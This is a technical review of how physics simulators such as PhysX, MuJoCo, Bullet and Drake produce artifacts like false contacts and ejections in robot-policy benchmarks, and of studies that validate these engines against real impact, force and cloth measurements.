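PhysX measures the distance between convex pieces with a standard method called GJK. The method works with a few points at a time, each of which is the difference between a point on one piece and a point on the other, and swaps them for better ones until it finds the shortest distance. When three of these points form a triangle, PhysX first checks that the triangle isn't degenerate, meaning so small or thin that rounding errors could spoil the calculation. PhysX 5.3.1 rejects a triangle with corners a, b and c if

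|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³

with lengths in metres. The length of the cross product is twice the triangle's area, so PhysX rejects every triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres. The threshold doesn't scale with the objects. With pieces as small as those in a basket wall, it rejects triangles that the method needs.

The search then stops before it finds the closest points and skips the check on whether the pieces are near enough to touch. PhysX goes on to build a contact from a face on the wrong side of one piece. The distance from that face is negative, so PhysX reports an overlap equal to the gap plus the thickness of the piece. In the episode with the 22-metre-a-second can, it reported an overlap of 27.5 millimetres between pieces that were 21 millimetres apart.

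Version 5.4.0 of PhysX lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only triangles smaller than about 0.06 square millimetres. To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues fed recorded positions to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator. The old version returned all 20 false contacts they had traced, and the new threshold removed all 20 while leaving four real contacts at the same depth. Upgrading the simulator may not bring the fix, however, because SAPIEN, which RoboTwin uses, still contained PhysX 5.3.1 in release 3.0.3.

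Zhou and colleagues then changed only this threshold in RoboTwin's engine and ran the policies again. LingBot-VA's successes on the five tasks rose from 89 to 98 of 100, and its episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to 0. The gain in successes is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone could explain it. Of the 83 starting arrangements scored in both engines, LingBot-VA succeeded on 8 only in the repaired engine and on 2 only in the original, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The evidence from HyVLA is much stronger, with successes rising from 269 to 290 of 300 and episodes with an artifact falling from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed, with 721 successes of 780 before the repair and 719 after.

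### The same overlap in three engines

The repair stops PhysX from reporting this false overlap, but PhysX still removes real overlaps just as abruptly. To compare only how engines remove overlaps, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at rest in the basket in 300 positions, nearly all with a real overlap. They counted the can as thrown if it left at 1 metre a second or more and moved at least 4 centimetres.

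| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Typical exit speed | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| PhysX, separation limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |
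| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed. MuJoCo's result depends on its soft default contact. With stiffer contact, which a tester might choose for more realistic impact forces, it threw eight times as many cans. In a separate test with a 20-millimetre overlap, Bullet pushed the can out at 1.02 metres a second, almost as fast as MuJoCo. When Zhou and colleagues raised Bullet's error reduction parameter to 0.8, the speed rose to 10.22 metres a second.

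PhysX can also produce a deep overlap without any false contact. In one of 13 standard collision scenes, a heavy cube landed on a light one, overlapped it by 32 millimetres and launched it at 63 metres per second. The new threshold made no difference because the overlap was real. MuJoCo showed no such error in any of the 13 scenes.

### Replaying an episode exactly

An artifact in a failed trial may not have caused the failure. To test whether it did, Zhou and colleagues replay the trial with one setting changed shortly before the artifact appears. Everything up to the change has to match the recording, or some other small difference could alter the outcome.

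According to NVIDIA's *Omniverse™ Physics and PhysX SDK Limitations*, PhysX keeps internal contact data that it can't save, so a replay that starts from a saved state in the middle of a contact may differ from the original. SimuGuard instead rebuilds the scene, applies every recorded motor command from the first step, and restores data that the benchmark changes between steps. On LIBERO, all 400 replays matched their recordings to the last bit when SimuGuard restored the solver's starting guess at each step, and none of 33 matched when it didn't.

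### Four ways to score a flagged trial

Zhou and colleagues compare four success rates for the five tasks. Each deals with the flagged episodes differently and rests on its own assumption.

| Score | Treatment of flagged episodes | Assumption | LingBot-VA | HyVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded outcome | Every ejection is the policy's fault | 83.1% | 90.0% |
| Replay | Repeat the recorded actions, limiting the object's separation speed around the artifact | The policy would have acted the same way without the ejection | 87.3% | 91.0% |
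| Exclusion | Leave them out | They are as hard as the other episodes | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Closed loop | Run the policy afresh with the limit on throughout | The limit changes nothing that the task needs | 87.1% | 78.4% |

LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes, and 59 episodes contained an artifact. In the replays, 21 failures became successes and 10 successes became failures, which raised the total to 227. Excluding the 59 flagged episodes leaves 197 successes in 201. The success rate over all 260 episodes would be 75.8% if every flagged episode had failed and 98.5% if every one had succeeded.

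The choice of score can reverse the ranking of the two policies. HyVLA leads by 7 percentage points in the reported scores, but LingBot-VA leads by 2 points under exclusion. The two policies do not differ reliably in the repaired engine, where LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 trials and HyVLA in 290 of 300.

The assumption behind the closed-loop score is the easiest to refute, because the limit interferes with ordinary handling. With the limit on throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate on a basket task with few artifacts fell from 90% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues prefer the replay score because it changes the physics of one object for only 0.3 seconds, but for both policies, exclusion comes closer to the result in the repaired engine. A replay repeats the recorded actions even when the object has moved from its recorded position, whereas the policy itself could adjust. Repairing the engine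 removes the need to choose between these scores. In a comparison of five models, it also brought their ranking closer to the one on a real robot, raising the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.97.

### Other benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues audited four other benchmarks. RoboLab and RoboDojo run on PhysX through Isaac Sim, while LIBERO and the household-task benchmark RoboCasa run on MuJoCo.

| Benchmark | Policy | Episodes | Reported success | Success without artifact episodes |
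|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, all 50 tasks | LingBot-VA | 2,060 | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| RoboLab | π0.5-DROID | 2,400 | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| RoboLab | GR00T N1.7-DROID | 2,400 | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| RoboDojo | XR-1 | 40 | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 400 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| RoboCasa | XR-1 | 300 | 61.7% | 62.7% |

Artifacts can be common and still barely change a score, because they seldom turn a success into a failure when a policy fails most of the time anyway. In a larger test on RoboDojo, with eight models and 2,880 episodes, removing the artifacts changed no model's score by more than a percentage point and left the models' ranking unchanged.

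The cause on RoboDojo differs from the one on RoboTwin. When PhysX runs on a GPU, it uses different contact code that doesn't use the faulty threshold, but it still reported false overlaps with thin walls. In two episodes that Zhou and colleagues examined, the overlap disappeared when they ran the same step on a CPU. They haven't found the error in the GPU code.

On MuJoCo, artifacts occurred in only 2 of the 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of the 300 RoboCasa episodes, and the objects involved moved slowly, at 1.6 metres a second or less. But one of these artifacts involved a false contact as large as any in PhysX. As a policy put a mug into a microwave, MuJoCo calculated that the mug overlapped a plate of the microwave by 243 millimetres, with a contact force of 412 newtons. MuJoCo's own distance calculation gave 1.4 millimetres. A damage model with a breaking strength of 100 newtons would have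 counted the mug as broken.

### False accidents and hidden drops

In a safety test, a false ejection looks like a robot throwing or dropping something. SimuGuard flagged 23% of LingBot-VA's episodes on the five tasks, so a test that counted thrown objects would have made the policy look dangerous. A damage score based on impact speed avoids the problems with peak force, but it would still be wrong here because the simulated speed is wrong. If a false overlap of 21.5 millimetres launched the 0.3-kilogram mug at 5.4 metres a second, the mug would have as much kinetic energy as if it had fallen 1.5 metres.

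Some of these events happen before the policy acts. In 650 of LIBERO's 2,000 stored starting arrangements, objects overlap the floor or the table by up to 38 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 metres a second, and they come to rest before the policy starts. Success rates are similar, at 96.2% for episodes that start with an overlap and 94.8% for the rest. However, a damage model that starts scoring at the first timestep would attribute these impacts to the policy.

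Objects that stick to an open gripper cause the opposite error. In one RoboLab episode, a drill hung from a single finger of the open gripper, beyond the edge of the table, where a real drill would have fallen to the floor. Zhou and colleagues searched for such cases by flagging episodes in which the object was touching only the fingers half a second after the gripper opened, then moved at least 10 centimetres with them within two seconds. This rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes, or 3.7%. The team checked 20 of these by eye and found the object stuck to the gripper or passing through it in 10.

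An ordinary success rate usually counts a stuck object as a failure because the object never reaches its place. Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes were successes. A drop test would count an episode with a stuck object as safe. Policies can also learn to rely on such errors if they occur during training. Zhou and colleagues haven't fixed this error, which has a different cause from the false overlaps in RoboTwin.

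### How far to trust the flags

SimuGuard looks for an object that has touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres a second and gains at least 0.35 metres a second in one 4-millisecond step. The object must then travel at least 4 centimetres. To exclude ordinary falls, the tool compares the object's speed with the speed gravity would give it over the same drop. It also discards cases where the robot pushed a container holding the object.

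These rules work well for the can task. Five robotics engineers, who didn't know where the clips came from, judged the motion implausible in 37 of 40 flagged clips and in none of 20 unflagged clips chosen to be difficult. On RoboLab and RoboDojo, only 26% and 30% of the flags, respectively, were correct. Many of the false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding on the table. A tester who treated every flag as a simulator error would therefore dismiss some genuine accidents.

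The depth of the reported contact helps separate real artifacts from false alarms. On RoboDojo, 24 of the 38 flags with contacts at least 3 millimetres deep were real, compared with 8 of the 62 with shallower contacts. Keeping only the flags with deep contacts raises the share that are real from 30% to 65%, but misses 29% of the real artifacts.

SimuGuard seems to miss few artifacts, since a check of 200 unflagged episodes on the two benchmarks found only one, an object stuck to the gripper. But one team member made these judgments from video, where a false contact is visible only if it moves something. Neither the viewer nor SimuGuard would detect a false contact that presses on a glass without moving it, and a damage model might still count the glass as broken.

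## Rigid-body simulation compared with physical measurements

Researchers found most of the errors described so far by comparing simulators with equations, with one another or with a viewer's sense of what looks plausible. A validation study compares a simulation with measurements of a real event. Published studies mostly measure how rigid objects move, which simulators predict fairly well. Fewer studies measure contact force, and simulations match those measurements less closely.

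### How a validation study works

To validate a simulation of a mug landing on a shelf, researchers first record a real landing, usually with motion capture, in which several cameras track reflective markers on the mug. They then start the simulated mug at the recorded position and speed, let it fall, and measure how far its path departs from the recorded one. If a robot moves the mug, they give the simulated robot the same commands or motor torques as the real one.

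The researchers can weigh the mug and measure its shape, but they can't measure a setting such as MuJoCo's time constant because it has no exact counterpart in the real mug. Instead, they try many values and keep the ones that bring the simulated path closest to the recorded one, a process called system identification. They then test the simulator with those values on recordings they didn't use for fitting.

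The last step matters because adjusting a free parameter can hide an error in the model. Researchers could match almost any peak force measured for the empty mug by adjusting the time constant. Only a second landing, with coffee in the mug, would reveal that MuJoCo's peak force grows faster with mass than a real spring's, as described earlier.

The risk of overfitting grows with the number of values that researchers can adjust. In *CLASH*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to as few as ten real collisions in which a robot arm hit a half-cylinder with a 3D-printed block. They first trained a neural network to imitate MuJoCo on 100,000 simulated collisions, then used the real ones to estimate friction and damping. They then adjusted the network itself, stopping after about ten small changes because a network can easily memorise ten examples. The adjusted network predicted the outcomes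 of real collisions better than MuJoCo did, which they attributed to effects that MuJoCo leaves out.

Researchers measure motion more often than force partly because cameras don't touch the object. A force sensor has to sit at or behind the contact, where its mass and softness can change the impact. But cameras are a poor substitute for a force sensor because they seldom show how long an impact lasts. The cube study below recorded 148 frames a second, which leaves almost 7 milliseconds between frames, and an impact between hard objects can be over in one millisecond.

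### 550 tosses of a cube

In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with 550 recorded tosses of a 10-centimetre, 0.37-kilogram acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction coefficient, stiffness and damping that gave the smallest combined error in position and rotation across all the tosses. They used timesteps of about 0.7 milliseconds and found that shorter ones didn't improve the predictions.

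| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% of cube width | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% of cube width | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% of cube width | 16.5° | 0.36 |

In Drake, the simulated cube was on average 13.5 millimetres from the real one, which is close for an object that tumbles and slides. Acosta and colleagues also considered Isaac Gym, but its users couldn't adjust contact softness at the time, and its accuracy on these tosses was quite poor without that adjustment.

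Acosta and colleagues scored the engines on the same 550 tosses they had used for fitting. Fitting only three settings can't overfit 550 tosses, so the errors would probably be similar for more tosses of the same cube. This comparison can't show whether the fitted values would also work for another object, a different table or a faster impact.

All three engines had trouble reproducing the cube's bounce. The real cube kept about an eighth of its speed after an impact. Drake and Bullet produced less bounce, which usually mattered little, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one had bounced and came to rest on a different face. MuJoCo's cube bounced more, but it sank deeper into the table, and its contacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces than those of the other engines. No setting fixed this for the tosses as a whole. In a head-on impact, an engine that produces no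 bounce underestimates the impulse by only 11%, so the impulse is less sensitive to this error than the final resting position is.

#### The best-fitting friction is not the real friction

Acosta and colleagues measured a friction coefficient of 0.18 by tilting the table surface until the cube slid. The best-fitting values in the simulation engines were 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36, even though the position error was sensitive to friction in every engine. They attribute the differences to each engine leaving out different effects, which the friction coefficient has to make up for. A fitted coefficient is therefore a correction specific to one engine and one kind of motion, and doesn't measure the friction of the surfaces themselves.

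This becomes a problem when a tester uses the fitted value for a different task. Suppose the friction coefficient between a gripper's pads and the mug is the same as it was between the table and the cube. If each finger presses with 10 newtons, the gripper needs a coefficient of at least 0.15 to hold the empty mug and 0.29 to hold the full one. At the real value of 0.18, it holds the empty mug and drops the full one. The simulated gripper would drop both mugs with Drake's fitted value and hold both with Bullet's. MuJoCo's fitted value gives the right result for both mugs, although MuJoCo reproduced the tosses least accurately.

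Stiffness is even harder to recover from recordings of motion, because above a certain threshold, changing it had little effect on the error in any of the three engines. Acosta and colleagues reasonably conclude that users who care about motion don't need to fit contact settings at length. But peak force depends on stiffness, and the recordings contain little information about it. In Drake's law without damping, the cube landing flat at 1 metre a second would produce a peak force of about 63 newtons at the fitted stiffness of 10,800 newtons per metre, and about 200 newtons at ten times that stiffness.

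#### A robot landing from a jump

The same study used 22 recorded landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues applied the measured motor torques to simulated robots in Drake and MuJoCo and compared the simulated motion with the recorded motion over 50 milliseconds around the first impact. They kept the window short so that other errors, such as wrong values for the springs in Cassie's legs, wouldn't build up. They also shifted the robot's recorded height by up to 2 centimetres so that the feet touched the ground at the right moment.

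Both engines closely reproduced the vertical speed of Cassie's pelvis, including how it changed during impact. This is encouraging for testing landing controllers in simulation, but Cassie suits soft contact models unusually well because its rubber foot pads and slightly flexible legs spread a landing over tens of milliseconds. A wide range of contact settings worked about equally well. The landings were also a weak test of friction, since the feet hardly slipped.

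### Six contact laws and 1,718 drops

Before Acosta and colleagues tested whole engines, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) tested the contact laws themselves, one impact at a time, in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*. A robot dropped a flat plastic object onto an aluminium surface, between two lubricated glass plates that kept its motion in one plane. Of 2,000 drops, 1,718 passed checks on the recording, such as constant energy in free fall. The team fitted curves to the object's motion before and after each impact to get precise velocities, then calculated the impulse.

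Basic mechanics narrows down what that impulse can be. If v is the velocity of the contact point before the impact, P the impulse and M the object's effective mass at that point (a matrix, because a push in one direction can also cause motion in another), the velocity afterwards is

v⁺ = v + M⁻¹·P

The surface can only push, the object can't move into the surface, and the impact can't add energy:

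v⁺ᵀ·M·v⁺ ≤ vᵀ·M·v

On a graph of sideways impulse against normal impulse, the energy condition allows every point inside an ellipse. The other conditions exclude part of the ellipse but still leave many possible impulses. A contact law selects one of them using a friction coefficient and a restitution coefficient.

Fazeli and colleagues compared six common contact laws. When they fitted each law to 120 drops, the friction coefficient came out between 0.06 and 0.12, but an inclined-plane test of the same two materials gave 0.3. Using the measured 0.3 made the predictions much worse. The researchers think the fitted coefficient includes the effects of vibration, small deformations and twisting friction, which all happen within a very short time. A slow slide down an incline involves little of these effects.

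The team also fitted the two coefficients to each drop separately, which gave the contact laws their best chance of matching the data. Even then, the laws could reproduce only 36% to 46% of the measured impulses, depending on the law. One reason is that friction in these laws can stop the contact point from sliding but can't reverse its direction, which happened in some real drops. The fitted coefficients also varied widely from drop to drop, so no single friction coefficient was correct for all of them. Measurement error accounts for an unknown part of the mismatch, although the team designed the apparatus to keep that error small.

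No contact law was best in every drop. The law named after Whittaker gave the best prediction in 31% of drops and the worst in 30%. A version of a law by Anitescu and Potra was best in 25% and never worst, which makes it preferable for a safety test.

In a companion paper, *Learning Data-Efficient Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), the same team found that models learned from a small number of drops outperformed the standard laws. One learned model let the surface apply a torque as well as a force, as a real contact patch does, and did significantly better than the rigid laws. Part of the error therefore comes from treating the contact as a single point, and better friction values can't remove that part.

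### Three engines with measured parameters

Fitting shows the best an engine can do. Many testers instead measure their objects, enter the values and leave the other settings alone. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested engines this way in *GAUGE*. They devised 22 kinds of experiment, eight with rigid objects and the others with rope, textiles and soft blocks or rods. They recorded 20 trials of each with 16 motion-capture cameras. They separately measured friction on an inclined plane, restitution on an air-bearing rail, and the stiffness of the soft materials.

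They simulated 14 of the experiments in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. For rigid objects, Isaac Sim used PhysX, Genesis used its own solver, and Newton used the MuJoCo solver. They took the physical parameters from the measurements, left all other settings at their defaults, and did not tune the results.

To score an engine, Wang and colleagues measured how far its simulated trajectory was from the average of the real trials, then divided by the same distance for a typical real trial. A score of 1 means the simulation was about as far from the average as a repeat of the experiment would be. For rigid objects, the score uses only position, so it doesn't measure whether a cube lands on the correct face. It uses the curvature at each marker for textiles and the areas of the triangles between markers for foam.

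| Experiment | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic corner piece slides off a slope and hits the table | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Plastic wedge falls into a groove | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Metal cube slides down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Rubber ball bounces | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Satin: stretching | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
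| Satin: bending | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Satin: flinging | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Soft foam: stretching | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Soft foam: shearing | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
| Soft foam: twisting | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |
| Soft foam: bending | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

No engine does best in every experiment. The table shows only one variant of each, which makes the ranking look more settled than it is. Isaac Sim's 0.17 comes from one of three turntable set-ups. In another, with the same metal cube, it scored 5.7 and Newton scored 2.0. Isaac Sim and Newton had similar scores in five of the six variants with falling wedges and pyramids, but the table shows the sixth, in which their scores differed.

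Newton's weakness with friction is more consistent. On one of the three slopes, the real trials hardly differed, apparently because the cubes stayed almost still. Isaac Sim and Genesis scored below 0.1 on that slope with all three materials, while Newton scored between 6 and 25. Wang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a friction limit that is too low in some directions, as in MuJoCo's pyramid, would let a cube slide when it should stay still. This case is worth checking first when testing whether a mug stays on a tilted tray.

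Scores from different experiments aren't directly comparable, because they depend on how much the real trials varied. Isaac Sim's score for the bouncing ball is 26 times its score for the sliding cube, but its position error is less than four times as large. The scores differ more than the errors because real balls bounced much more repeatably than real cubes slid.

#### Why the impacts went wrong

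All three engines still clearly fail to reproduce the bouncing ball. Part of Isaac Sim's error is in timing. When Wang and colleagues allowed the simulated trajectory to run ahead or lag behind, Isaac Sim's error score fell from 15.6 to 5.6, while the scores for Genesis and Newton's MuJoCo solver fell only from about 22.6 to just under 15. These two share a contact formulation that has no restitution coefficient, so a measured restitution of 0.58 cannot be entered directly. Their default damping suppresses bouncing, which would explain why their scores are nearly identical.

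The rigid-body simulations also ran at 180 steps a second, or 5.6 milliseconds per step. That is long for a hard impact, so a shorter step might improve some of these results.

The team also used a Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging metal balls in which a ball that swings into one end knocks out the ball at the other. In the real cradle, the last ball received 93% of the first ball's momentum, compared with about 19% in Isaac Sim and about 24% in the Newton simulator. Genesis didn't produce a usable run. At times a ball in the real cradle also hung still, and the longest of these pauses lasted 0.38 seconds on average. Isaac Sim and Newton produced no such pauses.

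This result may reflect a bad input more than bad engines. *GAUGE* also tests video-generating models, and the text prompt for the cradle gives the balls a restitution coefficient of 0.20. If each ball hits the next in turn, the last one leaves with a fraction

((1 + e)/2)⁴

of the first ball's speed, where e is the restitution coefficient. For 0.20 that is 13%. To get 93%, the coefficient would have to be about 0.96. If the engines received the same 0.20 as the video models, no accurate solver could have matched the real cradle.

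For a swinging pendulum, which involves no impacts, Isaac Sim and Newton produced periods within about 10% of the measured value. Genesis's period was off by a factor of 2.5, and its pendulum's energy rose by about 4% over the run.

#### Soft materials

The engines reproduced slow stretching of satin well, but not quick motion. With soft foam, even the best engine was at least ten times as far from the average as a real repeat. The engines ranked differently on soft and hard foam. Newton was slightly ahead of Isaac Sim and well ahead of Genesis at bending soft foam, but Genesis did best with hard foam, scoring 10 while the other two scored above 55.

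### Measured and simulated forces

Studies that compare forces directly are much smaller than these studies of motion. In *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had one finger of a robot hand tap a flat surface three times and sent the same commands to a simulated finger in MuJoCo, with the same starting position, controller gains and effort limit. The simulated force differed from the sensor's reading by 5.3 newtons (root mean square). That error is nearly as large as the force of about 6 newtons per finger that the controller aimed for when the same hand later gripped cardboard boxes.

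That figure comes from one finger and one sequence of three taps, and it doesn't isolate the contact model. Cha and colleagues also mention flexing in the real hand and differences in how the motors respond. The calculation compares the simulated and measured forces at each moment, so a simulated tap that comes slightly late adds to the error even if its peak is right. Their sensor took 90 readings a second, so it could have missed a short peak between readings.

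Slow forces are easier to match. In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the force needed to press real door handles (5.5 to 9.5 newtons) and to push a charger into real outlets (5.2 to 37.2 newtons). They then designed 3D-printed versions that need similar forces, along with simulated copies that run in the Newton simulator. After they tuned the stiffness and initial load of the simulated door handle, it reproduced the force measured on handles with three different printed springs.

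This match is a fit, since the simulation was tuned to the same measurements. The robot also moved at only 10 millimetres a second. The resistance comes from a simulated spring in the handle's joint, so the match is only weak evidence that the simulator models contact forces accurately. The approach is better suited to doors and switches, where a known mechanism supplies most of the force, than to dropped mugs.

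Rigid-body engines cannot produce some forces without an added model. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) tuned MuJoCo by hand against a real robot that fits electrical terminals, and found it well suited to the forces while the robot approaches and slides the part. The last movement bends a plastic hook until it snaps into place. The force there depends on how far the hook bends, so simulating it required separate models of the joint.

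Real fingertips also do not behave like the simple springs used in many engines. Holiday Robotics' *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) quotes measurements on a silicone fingerpad in which the force rose from 1.1 to 11.7 newtons as the indentation grew from 1.6 to 4.3 millimetres. A linear spring that matched the first reading would give only 3 newtons at the greater depth. A tester who fits such a spring to a light touch could therefore badly underestimate how hard a soft gripper squeezes when it closes further.

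Holiday Robotics built a contact model that stiffens with depth, but tested it only against a more precise calculation of the same equations. This test, which engineers call verification, shows that the program solves its equations correctly. Showing that the equations are right requires measurements on hardware.

#### Collisions with a robot arm

When a moving arm hits something, the quantity of interest is the peak force. *A low-cost and lightweight 6 DoF bimanual arm* (2025) reports eight tests in which ARMADA, a light robot arm, hit a force gauge while moving near its top speed. The peak force averaged 50.5 newtons and never exceeded 52.2. To predict this force, a simulation would have to reproduce the softness of both the arm and the gauge.

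The designers compare the result with the force of a human palm strike at a similar speed. They calculated that force as about 575 newtons, using an effective hand mass of 1.39 kilograms and an impact lasting 13 milliseconds. With the same mass and speed, an impact lasting 26 milliseconds would give half the force, so the estimate, like a simulated peak, depends on the assumed duration of the impact. None of the studies described here compares a measured peak force from an arm collision with a simulated one.

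### Edges, corners and the peaks nobody recorded

All three engines simulated a few of the cube tosses poorly. Acosta and colleagues couldn't find one property that distinguished these tosses, but many involved an edge or corner of the cube striking the table with friction. The rotation error in Drake averaged 16.5 degrees with a standard deviation of 20, largely because of tosses in which the simulated cube ended up on a different face from the real one. A tester therefore can't learn much about the worst landings from the average error.

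Simulations of Cassie had a similar problem when the robot landed on the backs of its feet. The real robot twisted a little, but both simulated robots twisted too much. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the real feet touched the ground over patches, which resisted the twist, while the engines modeled contact at points, which can't resist it.

Breakage tests depend heavily on such landings. A wine glass that tips over hits the table with its rim, and a mug that slips from a tilted gripper may land on its handle. The sideways impulse at that first hit sets the spin, and the spin determines which part hits next and how fast. If the engine gets the first impulse wrong, a damage model can score an impact on the base when the real mug would have landed on its handle.

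Good agreement in motion supports using a simulator to estimate the speed and approximate impulse of an ordinary impact, but not its peak force. A tester could check the peak force by dropping real mugs on a force plate from several heights, at several angles and with different amounts of coffee, then fitting the simulator's contact settings to some of the drops and predicting the others. If the impact lasts one millisecond, the sensor must take 10,000 readings a second to get ten during the contact, over a hundred times the rate in the finger-tapping test.

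## Cloth and cables

Six numbers describe a rigid mug's position and orientation, but a T-shirt can fold in countless ways. Engines represent the shirt as a mesh of triangles, often with several thousand corner points that all move separately. Cloth and cables also cause accidents that rigid objects can't. A gripper can snag a tablecloth, a towel can wrap around a glass, and a robot's elbow can catch a charging cable and pull the attached device off the table.

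### Three ways to simulate cloth

A mass-spring network models cloth as points with mass, connected by springs. Springs along the threads resist stretching, diagonal springs resist shearing, and springs that skip a point resist bending. The user sets the stiffness and damping of each kind, and the engine returns the position and speed of every point. The right stiffnesses depend on both the fabric and the mesh, so the user has to tune the springs again for a finer mesh. A spring that skips a point hardly shortens when the cloth bends gently, so the cloth bends too easily at first and then stiffens as it bends further.

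Position-based dynamics (PBD) doesn't calculate elastic forces. The engine moves each point to where its speed and gravity would take it, then shifts the points directly until the distances between them are right. If two equally heavy points should be a distance L apart but are ℓ apart, each correction moves both of them by

s·(ℓ − L)/2

where s is a stiffness between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. After n iterations, a single edge still has (1 − s)ⁿ of its excess length. With s at 0.1, 59% of the stretch remains after 5 iterations and 12% after 20, so the same setting gives a rubbery fabric in one simulation and a firm one in another. Shorter timesteps also stiffen the cloth, because the engine makes more corrections per second. A later version, XPBD, takes a physical stiffness and allows for the timestep. Its converged result no longer depends on the number of iterations, but a solver that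 stops early still leaves the cloth too stretchy.

A finite-element shell treats cloth as a continuous sheet. Each triangle stores energy when it stretches or shears, and each edge stores energy when the triangles on either side of it bend. The inputs are the stretch stiffness along the two thread directions, the shear and bending stiffness, and the mass per area, all of which a laboratory can measure on a fabric sample. Most such engines then look for the positions x that minimise

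‖x − x̃‖²/(2·Δt²) + E(x)

where x̃ is where the points would go without elastic or contact forces, the first term weights each point by its mass, and E is the stored energy. Besides positions, this model gives the stress in each triangle. Its typical errors come from the mesh and the timestep. The cloth can't form wrinkles smaller than a triangle, and long steps damp its motion, so fluttering dies away too soon.

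All three models need a value for air drag, which fabric tests don't supply. When T-shirt fabric of 150 grams per square metre moves flat-on through air at 2 metres a second, the drag is about 3 newtons per square metre, twice the fabric's weight. *FabricBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that handle fabric with two arms, varied the stretch stiffness, bending stiffness and mass per area from half to double their normal values. Folding hardly changed, and the result of flinging a garment flat depended mainly on air damping.

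### When layers pass through each other

Cloth is so thin that tunnelling happens at ordinary speeds. A sleeve moving at 2 metres a second covers 4 millimetres in a 2-millisecond step, more than the thickness of several layers. The engine can push a point out of a solid object such as a mug through the nearest surface, but cloth has no inside. Once a point has crossed a layer, the side it came from can't be determined from its position, and ordinary repulsion holds it on the wrong side. In a folded stack, pushing one layer out of its neighbour can also push it into the next. These errors appear as tangles that real cloth could not form.

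Incremental potential contact (IPC) prevents the crossing. It adds a barrier energy to the sum above for every pair of surfaces closer than a chosen distance d̂:

b = −(d − d̂)²·ln(d/d̂)

where d is the gap between them. The repulsion grows without limit as the gap closes, and at 1% of d̂ it is about 90 times as strong as at half of d̂. Before each update, the engine also works out whether any surfaces would meet on the way and shortens the movement if they would. A scene that starts without overlaps therefore never acquires any. *Codimensional Incremental Potential Contact* (2020) extended the method to thin materials.

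This guarantee takes a lot of computation. In the *FabricBench* tests, the IPC cloth in Genesis needed 35.9 milliseconds per step, against 4.8 for the solver that Hu and colleagues had built themselves. Friction is another weakness. IPC replaces sticking with a smooth ramp, so cloth in a gripper creeps at a speed of

v = ε·(1 − √(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the friction limit in use and ε the speed at which friction reaches full strength. At 75% of the limit, the cloth slides at half of ε. *No Free Slide* (2023) adds spurious contact forces to the list of IPC's errors.

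Vertex block descent (VBD), which Newton offers for cloth, minimises the same kind of sum by moving one point at a time while holding its neighbours fixed. Each of these small problems has only three unknowns, and a GPU can solve many at once. But a pull at one corner spreads slowly across a fine mesh, and VBD needs an extra rule to keep surfaces from crossing. *Neural Deformable Optimizer*, by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, uses a rule called Divide and Truncate, which cuts movements short after every iteration, and combines it with a neural network that proposes the movements. The resulting cloth never intersected itself or the body wearing it, while networks that predict a whole frame at once left hundreds to thousands of intersections per frame in the same sequences.

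### Three household fabrics in four engines

These guarantees don't establish whether simulated cloth moves like real cloth. *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a towel, a linen rag and a chequered rag, each 50 by 70 centimetres. Two robot arms held each cloth by two corners. In the dynamic task they flung it forward, and in the quasi-static task they lowered it slowly onto a table and dragged it. A depth camera recorded the cloth's surface as a cloud of points 30 times a second.

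The team simulated both tasks in MuJoCo with a mass-spring network, in Bullet and the open-source soft-body engine SOFA with finite elements, and in NVIDIA's Flex with position-based dynamics (PBD). Because some of these engines don't include robots, the simulation moved the held corners directly, so the study didn't test grasping. The team scored the fling only until the cloth touched the table, about three seconds in.

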